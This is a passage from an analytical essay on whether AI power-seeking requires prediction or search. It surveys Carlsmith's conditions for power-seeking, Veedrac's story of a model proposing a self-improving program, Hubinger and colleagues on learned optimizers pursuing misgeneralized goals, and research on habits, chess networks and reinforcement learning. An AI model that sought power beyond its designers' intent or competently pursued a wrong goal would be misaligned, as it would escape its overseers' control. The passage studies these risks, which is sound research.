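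A later essay, the second in Carlsmith's series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), sets stricter conditions for the central kind of case, in which an AI seeks power in ways its designers did not intend. The AI must be able to search over plans and choose among them, and this process must drive its behaviour on the occasion in question. A language model may write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting their effects. These conditions concern the moment of decision, so they are close to the sceptic's premise on its first reading. Carlsmith disagrees with the sceptic about the facts, because he thinks existing AI agents already meet several of the conditions, at least weakly.

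The 2021 report also sketches an argument for the same worry that doesn't assume planning. Suppose a system brings about a certain kind of outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances, and we have reason to expect the same in a new one. If gaining power would promote that outcome there, we should expect the system to seek power. The argument includes no claim about prediction, whether during the decision, in training or in the weights. It depends heavily on the expectation that the behaviour will carry over to the new circumstances. Carlsmith considers the argument stronger when it assumes something like planning, and weaker if training has selected against any power-seeking that developers could observe.

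Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) argues that the danger comes from competence itself. The post describes a text-predicting model with no goals and no memory. When a user asks for a better way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, the model replies with a short program that would query the model for ideas, query it again for code to carry out each idea, and run the code. The user declines to run the program, but Veedrac describes how it might have grown into a swarm of programs that improve themselves. In Veedrac's view, being extremely good at general tasks makes dangerous solutions available, and an agent merely carries them out. Search happens when developers build the model, "during backpropagation where nobody can be hurt", and again in the processes that the model's answers start.

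This is close to the view that only the deployed system matters, but it supports that view only weakly. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. Training that uses it explores possible networks, whereas Stockfish explores the consequences of possible actions. Veedrac also concedes that the model had some conception of what its program would do, so the story includes a prediction at the moment of answering. One reader, commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of the post, objected that it presented an intuition as an argument, and that agency and the power to optimise are clearly not independent on any reasonable definition.

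The story does show why we need to define the deployed system carefully. Veedrac's program puts the model in a loop that tries one idea after another, and this adds a kind of search that the model doesn't perform alone. Carlsmith gives a similar example of automated company strategy. One system generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, and a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. Together the three systems plan, even if none of them plans alone. Leela's network likewise regains tree search when someone runs it inside the full engine.

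### When the origin is worth knowing

The objector's best answer grants that the weights determine behaviour and points out that nobody can check that behaviour everywhere. Engineers can run a network on any position they like, but not on every position. They have to judge the rest from test results, T, and whatever else they know, including the system's history, H. It can easily be true that

P(success on a new input | T, H) ≠ P(success on a new input | T)

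even though H would be redundant for someone who could work out everything that the weights imply.

Block's machine, for example, can converse as sensibly as a person for an hour. But someone who knows how the team built it can predict two failures that might not show up in that hour. It has nothing to print once the recorded conversations end, and it cannot discuss anything that happened after the team finished. Block accepted both limits and replied that people also have limits, since they die and may not follow the news. The man with the card from the Left-or-Right game has the same problem once the payoffs change.

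*Agents are dangerous*, an introductory text on the theory of agents, says more generally that a system with general-purpose search can optimise in any domain its world model covers. For a system that only approximates this structure, the text calls the effect on its reach very unclear. If stored results are useful only near the situations searched during training, a search-free system would pose little threat in unfamiliar ones. That would be reassuring, and the reassurance would come partly from how the system was trained.

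This answer replaces the objector's original claim, that the chess player fails to pursue a goal without prediction, with the claim that it will fail in some situations. The objector then has to say which ones, preferably before the tests. Anyone who expected DeepMind's network to fail outside its training positions would have been wrong about the puzzles, nearly all of which were new to it.

Such a limit protects people only if a system has to exceed it before it can do harm. Carlsmith distinguishes a system that would stay aligned on every physically possible input from one that stays aligned on the inputs it actually receives, and says we ultimately care about the second. The same goes for competence. A system trained on many examples of fraud could defraud people by familiar methods even if it were bad at inventing new ones.

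## The case that stored answers reach only as far as training did

Search during training can be real foresight even if the trained network can't produce any more of it. If a search-free chess network's stored results lead to a bad move in some position, it can't work out a better one, whereas a program that searches can start again from the position on the board. People who take this intermediate view can agree with the objector that the foresight came from training, and with the other side that the network now pursues its goal without searching. They also expect such a system to fail in situations unlike those in training, especially where the results of actions, or the value of those results, have changed since.

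### Direct and amortized optimization

The AI researcher Beren Millidge offered useful terms for this view in 2022. Optimization means finding whatever scores best on some measure. A direct optimizer computes an answer to each problem when it arrives. An amortized optimizer uses a function, learned beforehand from many solved problems, that turns a problem into an answer. It is called amortized because the large amount of computation spent on learning is spread over many later uses, each of which takes little.

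Millidge's formulas come from statistics, where the problem is to estimate an unknown quantity θ from an observation x. In slightly tidied notation, direct optimization is

θ* = argmin_θ KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)]

Here argmin means "the value that makes what follows as small as possible". The distribution p describes how θ and x occur together, q is an estimate of θ built for this particular x, and KL measures how far q is from p. The system adjusts its estimate until the fit is as close as possible, then does the whole job again for the next x. Amortized optimization is

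φ* = argmin_φ E_D[L(θ*, f_φ(x))]

D is a collection of observations paired with their solutions. The function f, usually a neural network, has weights φ. L measures the error between f's answer and the known solution, and E_D averages that error over the collection. Once training has found good weights, the system answers a new observation x by running it through f.

For a chess player, the observation is the position s and the solution is the best move a*:

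- Direct: a = argmax_a Q(s, a), where a search from s computes Q
- Amortized: φ* = argmin_φ E_D[L(a*, f_φ(s))], and then a = f_φ*(s)

The direct player searches from the position on the board. The amortized player finished its minimization before that position appeared, so it only runs the position through a fixed function. The ChessBench network trained to copy Stockfish's moves fits the amortized formula exactly, with those moves as the solutions. The full AlphaZero program is a hybrid because its tree search relies on a network's stored estimates.

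A direct optimizer is limited mainly by time and computing power. With enough of both, tree search can play chess arbitrarily well from the rules alone. An amortized player needs millions of examples, and its skill in new positions depends on how well the network generalises from them.

Millidge concluded from this difference that amortized optimizers are likely to be much safer than direct ones. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can behave in ways unlike anything it did before, so its designers can control little except its goal. An amortized optimizer should stay fairly close to what it did in training, because current networks almost certainly cannot generalise accurately to arbitrarily distant situations. More training should bring shrinking gains rather than a sudden jump, and designers can shape the system through its data as well as its goal. Millidge also expected advanced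 AI to combine both methods.

Some of the objections readers raised weaken the claim considerably. Staying near the training data is reassuring only if the data are harmless. If a direct optimizer produced the examples and some of its plans were harmful, the network would learn those too, and finding them in the data could be as hard as monitoring the optimizer. Developers can also use computing power to add new solutions to the data, as DeepMind did when AlphaZero searched during self-play, and each round extends what the network can do. Another reader asked how anyone could predict a network's behaviour far from its training data, given that nobody can list all the situations it might meet there. Millidge had appealed to scaling laws, which describe how networks improve with size and data, but these mostly cover performance on data like the training data.

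### When training favours search at run time

Millidge also allowed that an amortized network might learn to carry out direct optimization internally. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had already asked when training would produce such a network. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for one that scores well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A chess network trained on Stockfish's labels may likewise do no searching of its own, or it may have learned to search.

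Their main argument concerns variety. Suppose training can apply P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the range of candidate policies. The environment contains N kinds of situation, each requiring completely different behaviour. Training can tune the response to each kind directly, or it can build a system that applies x bits of search of its own whenever it meets a situation. Building that ability costs f(x) bits. What remains has to be divided among all N kinds of situation, but the system can apply its own search in full to whichever one turns up. The best amount of run-time search is therefore

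x* = argmax_x [(P − f(x))/N + x]

In an invented example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x², so that each increase in search strength takes more to build than the last. The bracket is largest at x = N/20, as long as P is at least f(x). The results for three environments are as follows, in bits per situation.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best run-time search (x) | Direct tuning | Total | Total with no run-time search |
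| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With 20 kinds of situation, run-time search hardly helps, and it is better to prepare nearly everything during training. With 200, training can prepare so little for each kind that the best policy relies entirely on its own search. Hubinger and colleagues compare plants, whose fixed responses have to suit a wide range of conditions, with animals that can work out what to do in the conditions they meet.

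They call this a toy model and acknowledge that N is vague. The vagueness matters in chess, where the same patterns recur across an enormous number of possible positions, so tuning that helps in one position also helps in many others. DeepMind's network could solve puzzles it had never seen, so for the formula, chess must contain far fewer kinds of situation than positions. Counting every position separately would therefore overstate the case for run-time search.

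Other features of training also affect whether a network searches or stores answers. Training tends to favour simple policies, and a search procedure can be simpler than a long list of responses. For example, a program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of the turns through one large maze. A preference for speed favours stored answers, since looking one up is quicker than searching. Memory favours search, because a network that can save intermediate results can continue a calculation for longer. Learning to predict people may favour search too, because people plan, and a network could use what it learned about predicting their plans to make its own. Even where search would be the best policy, training might not produce it, because training improves a network in small steps and a half-built search procedure may be useless.

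In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that training focused on heuristics prepared in advance did not scale to chess and Go. They suggested that a plain network trained by reward to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. Some networks now play strong chess without a separate search algorithm. Either they do some search internally, for which there is some evidence, or good chess requires less search than Hubinger and colleagues supposed.

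The difference also affects what happens when a system fails. Hubinger and colleagues describe a program that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach red things rather than doors. If it searches for routes, then in a maze with blue doors and red objects, it could find its way to the red objects very efficiently. A program with only prepared routes is more likely to get lost. A system that pursues the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation is therefore less worrying if it is also bad at achieving that goal.

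### Changing what an outcome is worth

Psychologists can tell stored responses from foresight by behaviour alone. A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because pressing in that cage has been rewarded before. *Place vs. Response Learning* recounts that in the 1980s Adams, Dickinson and others began to distinguish the two by making the food unappealing.

Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, describe the procedure.

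1. The rat learns to press the lever for food.
2. The experimenters let it eat the food and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. The lever plays no part in this stage.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenters count how often it presses.

Withholding the food in the last stage prevents the rat from learning by new experience that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. It can only combine two things it already knows, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. Rats with moderate training, for instance four daily sessions, press much less, while those with extensive training, for instance fifteen sessions, keep pressing. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual.

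Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained the results with two algorithms. Tree search works out the consequences of an action, including which food it brings, so a change in the food's value immediately changes the value of pressing. Caching stores one number for the action, its expected long-run reward. The number was correct when the rat learned it, but it doesn't record which food the action brings. Drummond and Niv add that the stored number can't be partly corrected, because it is the sum of all later rewards, with no record of how much each contributed.

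Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain runs both caching and search and follows whichever gives the more certain estimate. Caching needs a lot of experience before its estimates are reliable, which would explain why habits appear late. Search becomes less reliable with every step it looks ahead, which would explain why actions close to the reward tend to stay goal-directed. Drummond and Niv note that expert chess players describe a similar shift, from mostly judging positions by experience in the middle of a game to working through the possible replies near the end.

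The Left-or-Right game shows what the test can detect. Left yields 9 after reply A and 1 after reply B, while Right yields 4 after A and 3 after B. One player looks ahead, and another reads a card with the values "Left 1, Right 3". A third player has a card with the entries "Left ends in reply B, Right ends in reply B" and an up-to-date list of payoffs. All three players learn of any change in the payoffs before each game. The table gives each player's move and the resulting payoff against a competent opponent.

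| Change since the cards were written | Player who looks ahead | Card with values | Card with outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Right, 3 | Right, 3 | Right, 3 |
| Right then B falls from 3 to 0 | Left, 1 | Right, 0 | Left, 1 |
| Right then A falls from 4 to 0 | Left, 1 | Right, 0 | Right, 0 |

The player with the value card fails as soon as a relevant payoff changes. Knowing about the change doesn't help him, because nothing on the card connects the 3 to reply B. The player with the outcome card adapts when Right then B loses its value, since she can look up where each move ends and what that result is now worth. But she fails when Right then A becomes worthless, because the opponent now has a reason to choose A and her card still lists B as the reply. The player who looks ahead works out the opponent's choice again each time, so he is right in all three cases.

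The outcome card is a small version of the successor representation, which stores how often each later situation is likely to follow a given one, with distant situations counting for less. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, use it to show how the learning process behind cached values could support behaviour that looks like planning. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, the successor representation responds to changes in what outcomes are worth but has difficulty when the path between situations, or the best behaviour along it, changes. People show the same difficulty. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that tests the two kinds of change separately. The experimenters teach people two sequences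 of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then swap either the rewards or the final images, show people only the later part of each sequence, and ask which starting image they now prefer.

Millidge later helped to find an even simpler way to pass the original test. In one experiment, rats learned that one lever went with pleasant sugar juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. When experimenters put them in a state of salt deprivation they had never experienced, they went straight to the salt lever. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, explain this without any look-ahead. Their model keeps a separate stored value for each type of reward and weights it by current need:

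V(x) = Σ m_i V_i(x)

V_i is the expected amount of reward type i from situation x, and m_i is how much the animal wants that type now. When the need for salt rises, the total changes immediately. The model can adapt only to changes in the types of reward it has tracked separately, but a system that passes the spoiled-food test may still be using only stored values.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a system lacks a model either. In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), Harm van Seijen and colleagues adapted the test for learning programs and applied it to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of its environment and searches with it. MuZero did not adapt effectively. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). In their version, a program learns to move around an environment with two exits,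 one worth 4 and the other 2. The researchers then cut the first exit's reward to 1 and let the program practise only in a small zone around that exit. A program that uses its model well should now head for the other exit from almost everywhere outside that zone, even without revisiting those places.

PlaNet and DreamerV2, two well-known programs that learn models from images, both adapted poorly. To find out why, Wan and colleagues compared three simple programs that had learned models and performed about equally well before the change. The first looked one step ahead and then relied on stored values, which it updated only for its current location. It failed because the stored values outside the practice zone were outdated. The other two updated randomly chosen locations. One of these predicted two steps ahead, and its predictions depended on the behaviour it had learned for the old rewards,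 much like the outcome card. The other predicted only one step at a time, so its predictions didn't depend on later behaviour. Only this program learned to go to the other exit.

This result means the intermediate view needs to change. The successful program did most of its planning in the background, before it reached the locations where the results mattered. It adapted because the planning continued after the reward changed, with a model that was not tied to the old behaviour. A search at the moment of action can still fail if it ends in stored values that are out of date, and both AlphaZero and Stockfish end their searches in stored judgments. The important difference is whether a system can still use new information to revise its values. A frozen network with no outside search can do that only if it carries out the calculation internally.

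The same test could be run on language models. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose training two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and one at length, then making one of the rewards worthless and testing both copies without feedback. They have not run the experiment, and they warn that behaviour alone would reveal little, because a simple task can be solved in many ways. They would also switch off the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response, if they could identify it. They note that the contrast between brief and extensive training is unreliable even in people, because five attempts to produce habits in healthy volunteers through very long training all failed.

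### Unfamiliar boards and a different goal

Chess variants provide a rougher version of the test. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Anna Mészáros, Patrik Reizinger and Ferenc Huszár trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's chosen moves from ChessBench. They first removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions, which arise when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece, made up less than half a percent of the data.

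The network completed 54.7% of puzzles with the unfamiliar combinations of pieces, close to its 58.8% on ordinary puzzles. A third queen moves like the other two, so the network could apply what it had already learned, and a puzzle usually requires only a few moves. On stranger, invented positions with up to fifteen white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's top move. The network had learned how the pieces move well enough to apply the rules in almost any position, but its ability to choose the best move did not extend as far.

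The researchers also tested the network on whole games of two chess variants. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row and keeps the usual goal. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces instead of by checkmate. In each variant, the network played 500 games against five versions of a chess engine on its lowest settings. The engine was Stockfish for Chess960 and Fairy-Stockfish, which is built for chess variants, for Horde. The network also played on Lichess.

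| Game | Relative Elo | Place among six players | Share of points | Lichess rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard chess | +88 | 3rd | 61% | 1550 |
| Chess960 | −110 | 5th | 36% | 1571 |
| Horde | −350 | 6th | 15% | 1178 |

The relative ratings in each tournament average zero, so they show how the network did against that set of opponents and are not on a common scale. Still, their order is what the intermediate view predicts. The network did worse against its opponents when the starting position changed, and much worse when the goal changed too. It did worse in Chess960 even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides, so unfamiliar opening moves were not the only problem.

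On Lichess, however, the network's Chess960 rating was about the same as its standard rating. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the pieces hurts both the network and its human opponents. Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position and is hurt much less. If this is right, stored answers are a disadvantage mainly against an opponent who can work out new ones. The Lichess evidence is limited because the network played only 100 games of each kind and the researchers could not choose its opponents.

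Horde is a less fair test of foresight than it looks. The rats had a chance to learn that the food was bad, but the network had no input that could show the goal had changed. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde either, and more searching would not help, because its search looks for checkmate and White has no king. Fairy-Stockfish can play because its programmers wrote in the new goal, which its search could then use in every position. Changing the network's goal would have required new labels and retraining. The network did win some Horde games, more as Black than as White. Capturing pieces, which is usually good in ordinary chess, also served Black's new goal.

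The network was also weak to begin with. Its Lichess rating of 1550 put it slightly below the middle of the site's players and far below DeepMind's network. It had learned only to copy moves, the least successful method in DeepMind's comparison, and its training used 256 examples per step, compared with DeepMind's 4,096. This weakness may partly explain its poor results in the variants, and a stronger network could adapt better.

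### Two failures in ordinary games

DeepMind's much stronger network has trouble even in standard chess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* describes two failures, the first of which involves repetition. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current position and can't detect whether it has occurred before. It may therefore repeat moves in a game it is winning. The team added a check outside the network that sets a move's chance of winning to 50% if the move would complete a threefold repetition. This prevents the immediate mistake, but the program still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition later.

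The network trained by Mészáros and colleagues has the same weakness. It drew 41% of its fast standard games on Lichess but only 5% of its tournament games against Stockfish, which can anticipate repetitions. Missing information causes this failure more than missing search does, since look-ahead can't recover what happened earlier in the game. A search could still avoid repetitions that arise within the lines it explores.

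The second failure occurs when the DeepMind network is winning easily. Its training labels treated every forced checkmate alike, however many moves it would take. In one game against a person, a small version of the network could have forced mate in three moves, but it chose a move that forced mate in five. Both moves fell in the top value band, so their values gave no basis for choosing the faster one. The network evaluates each position afresh, so on the next turn it may choose a move that belongs to a different plan. It can therefore keep making winning moves without finishing the game.

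Wandering is risky because every extra move is another chance to blunder. If the chance were 1% per move, a player who finished in three moves would avoid a blunder 97% of the time, compared with about 61% for one who took fifty. Stockfish avoids this problem because its search finds the mate and counts the moves.

The team addressed this by using Stockfish again, this time during play. When the network rates all of its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish confirms that they are winning, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish prefers. The most prominent search-free player therefore did use search when choosing moves, to finish games it had nearly won. Better labels might also have worked. A tablebase that records the number of moves to checkmate lets a player take the shortest route every time without searching, and such labels could have taught the network to prefer a mate in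 three to a mate in five.

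## Whether trial and error in a simulator counts as prediction

When a search engine such as Stockfish serves as a teacher, it examines several moves from one position before any of them is played. Many systems that act without search had no such teacher. They acted in a simulator, and training adjusted their weights based on the results. Even if these systems got their foresight from training, as an objector can still say, it is less clear that the training itself involved any, because the simulator produced the consequences of each action only after the learner had taken it.

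### One update, two sources of experience

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, stores an action-value Q for every action in every situation. Suppose the learner takes action A in situation S, receives reward R and ends up in situation S′. It then changes the stored value:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ max_a Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

Here γ is the discount factor, and α, a number between 0 and 1, scales the change. The bracket is the new estimate of the action's value, made after seeing its result, minus the stored value. If the stored value is 0.50, the action brings no reward, and the best action in the new situation has a value of 0.80, then with γ = 0.95 the bracket is 0.76 − 0.50 = 0.26. With α = 0.1, the stored value rises to 0.526.

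*Model-Based RL* pairs this with a planning method called Q-planning. The program picks a situation and an action at random, gets a reward and a next situation from a model, and applies the same formula. If the model returns what the world returned, the stored value again rises to 0.526. Given enough tries of every action in every situation, and a suitably shrinking α, Q-learning arrives at the best policy for the real environment and Q-planning at the best policy for the model. The Dyna-Q maze learner combines the two methods, with one line of its program for real steps and an identical line for imagined ones.

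We therefore can't tell from the calculation whether a learner is planning, because the only difference is where R and S′ came from. Either way, the formula contains a forecast of the weak kind, since max_a Q(S′, a) estimates the reward that will follow S′, and the learner uses that estimate to correct the forecast it made one step earlier.

### Learning from the result alone

The basic policy-gradient rule does without even that forecast. The learner has a policy π with weights θ and no stored values. It plays to the end and adds up its rewards to get the return, G. Then, for each action A that it took in a situation S, it makes this change:

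θ ← θ + αG ∇ log π(A | S)

The last part, ∇ log π(A | S), is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely in that situation. The weights move further in that direction when the return is higher, and in the opposite direction when the return is negative.

In the Left-or-Right game, a competent opponent always chooses reply B, so Left yields 1 and Right yields 3. Suppose a learner starts with equal scores for the two moves, so that it picks each half the time, and let α be 0.1. If it goes Left and gets 1, the chance of Left rises to 52.5%, while if it goes Right and gets 3, the chance of Right rises to 57.4%. Trying either move makes it more likely, but the better move gains more from each try. Over many games, the learner comes to prefer Right if the changes are small enough. Each update uses one reward that the learner received and includes no term for what the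 other move would have yielded. The learner doesn't need to know the rules or that it has an opponent.

A little calculus explains why this works. For a single decision, the expected return is J = Σ π(a)G(a), where G(a) is the average return from action a. Since ∇π = π ∇ log π,

∇J = Σ G(a) ∇π(a) = Σ π(a) G(a) ∇ log π(a) = E[G ∇ log π(A)]

The last expression is an average over actions the policy takes, so a learner can estimate it just by acting. In longer episodes, the probabilities of the environment's responses don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient.

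Developers rarely use the rule in this bare form, because returns vary widely from one game to the next. They also train a critic, which forecasts the return from each situation, and they replace G with the return minus the forecast. If the critic forecasts 2 in the Left-or-Right game, a learner that goes Left and collects 1 has done 1 worse than forecast, and the chance of Left falls to 47.5%. Subtracting the forecast reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction. Strong policy-gradient players usually have a critic, so their training does include predictions, though only of how well things will turn out.

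### From imagined games to simulated roads

The objection plainly fits Dreamer, a program that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2020. Dreamer learns a model of its environment from images, uses the model to generate sequences of what would follow from its actions, and improves its policy on those sequences. The finished policy then acts without search. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) describes SimPLe, a program for Atari video games that also updates its policy only with experience from a learned model. For each game, SimPLe used 102,400 real steps, about two hours of play, and about 15.2 million steps generated by the model. Both programs have something close to a world model in LeCun's sense and use it to train the policy in advance.

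TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program from the early 1990s, learned by playing against itself, without using tree search as a teacher. But it chose each move by working out every position it could reach with the current dice roll and taking the one its network rated highest. Later versions also considered the opponent's possible replies. Because it looked ahead slightly on each move, TD-Gammon isn't a pure case of trial and error.

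DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, comes closer. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and can see where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. Each player has about 10⁶⁶ possible arrangements, and Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, judged existing search methods unworkable. Their network learned only from games it played against itself. They calculated returns over whole games, whereas Q-learning uses a forecast in place of the rewards after the next step.

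DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on the online games platform Gravon and placed third among its human players. In those matches, a filter looked two steps ahead to catch blunders, but it affected fewer than 1.5% of turns and did not significantly improve results against a version of DeepNash without it.

More recently, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with less help. It learned a strategy game in which each player sees only the squares next to their own territory, and it had no human games to copy. The only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, although its practice games lasted about 730 turns on average. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18.

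Self-play also works outside games. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in simulated traffic, where one network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. The rewards encouraged reaching a destination and discouraged collisions, running red lights and harsh braking. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. The finished policy averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents.

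In a separate test built from recordings of real traffic, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the team judged that it could have avoided only five. The team also reports that the policy shows long-horizon planning, though it has no planning or search module. This observation is about how the policy drives and doesn't establish what the network computes. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tried to reproduce this work with different software and several changes to the training, but did not reach the same performance.

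### Whether the simulator is a model

By the textbook definition, a simulator is a model, and training a policy in one is planning. The objector can add that, as *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* points out, learning to drive this way takes far more experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads. Simulated crashes show in advance what a way of driving would lead to, and if the finished policy avoids such crashes on the road, it does so because they happened in the simulator first.

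Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model more narrowly, as reversible access to the way the environment works. A program with reversible access can return to the same situation repeatedly and try a different action each time. Without it, the program has to continue from wherever its last action left it, as people do in real life. AlphaZero's tree search needs reversible access because it follows hundreds of lines of play from one position. DeepNash learned without it, by playing games from start to finish. On this definition, the same simulator can be a model for a search program and an ordinary environment for a self-play learner.

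The distinction isn't exact, because a simulator also lets developers choose where an episode starts. An untrained network almost never captures the enemy base in Generals.io by chance, so Straka and colleagues began with practice games with the bases two to six squares apart, and increased the distance as the network improved. They could not have done this in ranked games against people. But an easier starting point doesn't let the learner compare two moves from the same position.

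In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar distinction between two kinds of creature. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries actions more or less blindly and repeats the ones that bring rewards. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first tests its options on an inner model of the world, so it can reject a fatal action without trying it.

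Dreamer is Popperian during training, while DeepNash is Skinnerian because it learns that a line of play loses by playing it and losing. The driving policy is also Skinnerian, but the policy and its developers together look more Popperian, since bad driving strategies fail in the simulator before anyone tries them on a road.

It also matters whether the simulator stands in for something else. When Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games of Generals.io in their simulator, every square matched the official game on every turn, so a game played in the simulator is a real game of Generals.io. A driving simulator stands in for real streets, and its simulated drivers may behave differently from real ones. Anyone who relies on it before putting a car on the road is relying on predictions. The objection therefore applies somewhat to the driving policy and very little to Stratego or Generals.io.

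An objector could reply that practice games count as prediction because they come before the real match and prepare the player for it. But all learning from experience prepares the learner for what comes later. If that is enough to count as prediction, the sceptic's premise means only that a dangerous system must have learned from something.

### Memory used as a model

A similar question arises for most programs that practise in the real world, because they store their experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. Van Hasselt and colleagues count this as planning, which they define as using extra computation, without new data, to improve predictions or behaviour. As long as a program queries only actions it has already taken, a replay buffer can return the same results as an accurate model. Alver and Precup also class the buffer as a kind of model. Dyna-Q's imagined steps in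 the maze were replayed experience too.

A replay buffer contains only the results of actions already tried, so it is little use for looking ahead from a new situation. In a small maze of four rooms, van Hasselt and colleagues found that a program with a learned model did better when it searched further ahead from its current square. But they also found that replaying stored steps can improve a policy in the background at least as well as imagining new ones. They adjusted Rainbow DQN, an Atari program with a replay buffer, to learn from about as little play as SimPLe. It matched SimPLe's median score across 26 games after 70,000 real steps, and by 100,000 it scored about 25% higher. It used 3.2 million replayed steps, while SimPLe used 15.2 million imagined ones.

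They had expected this result because an inaccurate model can teach a program about events that would never happen. This is also a good reason not to call replay prediction, since a stored step has already happened and can't turn out to be false the way a prediction can, though it may later become a poor guide.

Robots can learn quickly in the real world. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) gave an untrained network control of the twelve joints of a four-legged robot. On a floor covered with foam tiles, the robot was inching forward unsteadily after five minutes and walking within 20. It also learned to walk on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. Each run used about 20,000 real time steps and no simulated ones. An early version of the reward measured the robot's speed in the direction its body pointed, so the robot learned to dive onto its head, which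 counted as moving forward fast.

The work did involve some prediction. A critic estimated how well each movement would turn out, using a formula much like the one for Q-learning, and the program updated the critic 20 times from stored experience between actions. The team had also tested design choices in simulation, including joint limits, without which the simulated robot made no progress. But the learning program did not predict what position a movement would leave the robot in.

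Another team trained the same type of robot with a learned model that generated extra experience. According to Smith and colleagues, that robot took about an hour and 72,000 time steps to learn to walk. The comparison shows that a robot can learn to walk quickly without such a model. It doesn't show that the model slowed learning, because the projects differed in other ways, including how the robots got up after a fall.

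### Consequences without any forecast

Natural selection does not even need a critic. Perolat and colleagues based DeepNash's training on the replicator equation, a formula from evolutionary game theory:

dπ(a)/dτ = π(a)[Q(a) − Σ π(b)Q(b)]

In biology, π(a) is the share of a population with trait a, Q(a) is the fitness of that trait, the sum is the average fitness, and τ is time. A trait spreads if organisms with it leave more offspring than average. Suppose half of a population goes Left, with fitness 1, and half goes Right, with fitness 3. The average is 2, so the share going Right grows at an initial rate of 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5. DeepNash has to estimate Q from its games, but a population needs no estimate because births and deaths change the shares directly.

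*Model-Based RL* classifies evolutionary methods as planning because they search through possible plans. But the textbook also defines planning by its use of a model, so the label suits a program that tests candidates in a simulator but not natural selection, which acts on organisms in the real world.

The table lists the cases roughly from most prediction to least.

| Learner | Source of the consequences | Forecasts during training | Explicit look-ahead when acting |
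| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dreamer | A learned model | Next states and outcomes | None |
| TD-Gammon | Games against itself | Outcomes of positions within reach | One move or more |
| Driving policy | Simulated traffic | Outcomes, in a stand-in for real roads | None |
| DeepNash | Games against itself | Outcomes | A two-step check for blunders |
| Generals.io network | Games against itself | Outcomes | None |
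| Walking robot | Real ground, with replay | Outcomes | None |
| Natural selection | Real lives | None | Depends on the organism |

Only natural selection involves no forecasts at all, but that one case is enough to show that competence can arise without them. Bacteria, for example, evolve resistance to antibiotics even though researchers keep designing new drugs. Neither the bacteria nor anything acting on their behalf foresees what a drug will do. Even if bacteria have no goals, as a sceptic may object, they effectively resist people's efforts to stop them, which the premise suggested would require prediction.

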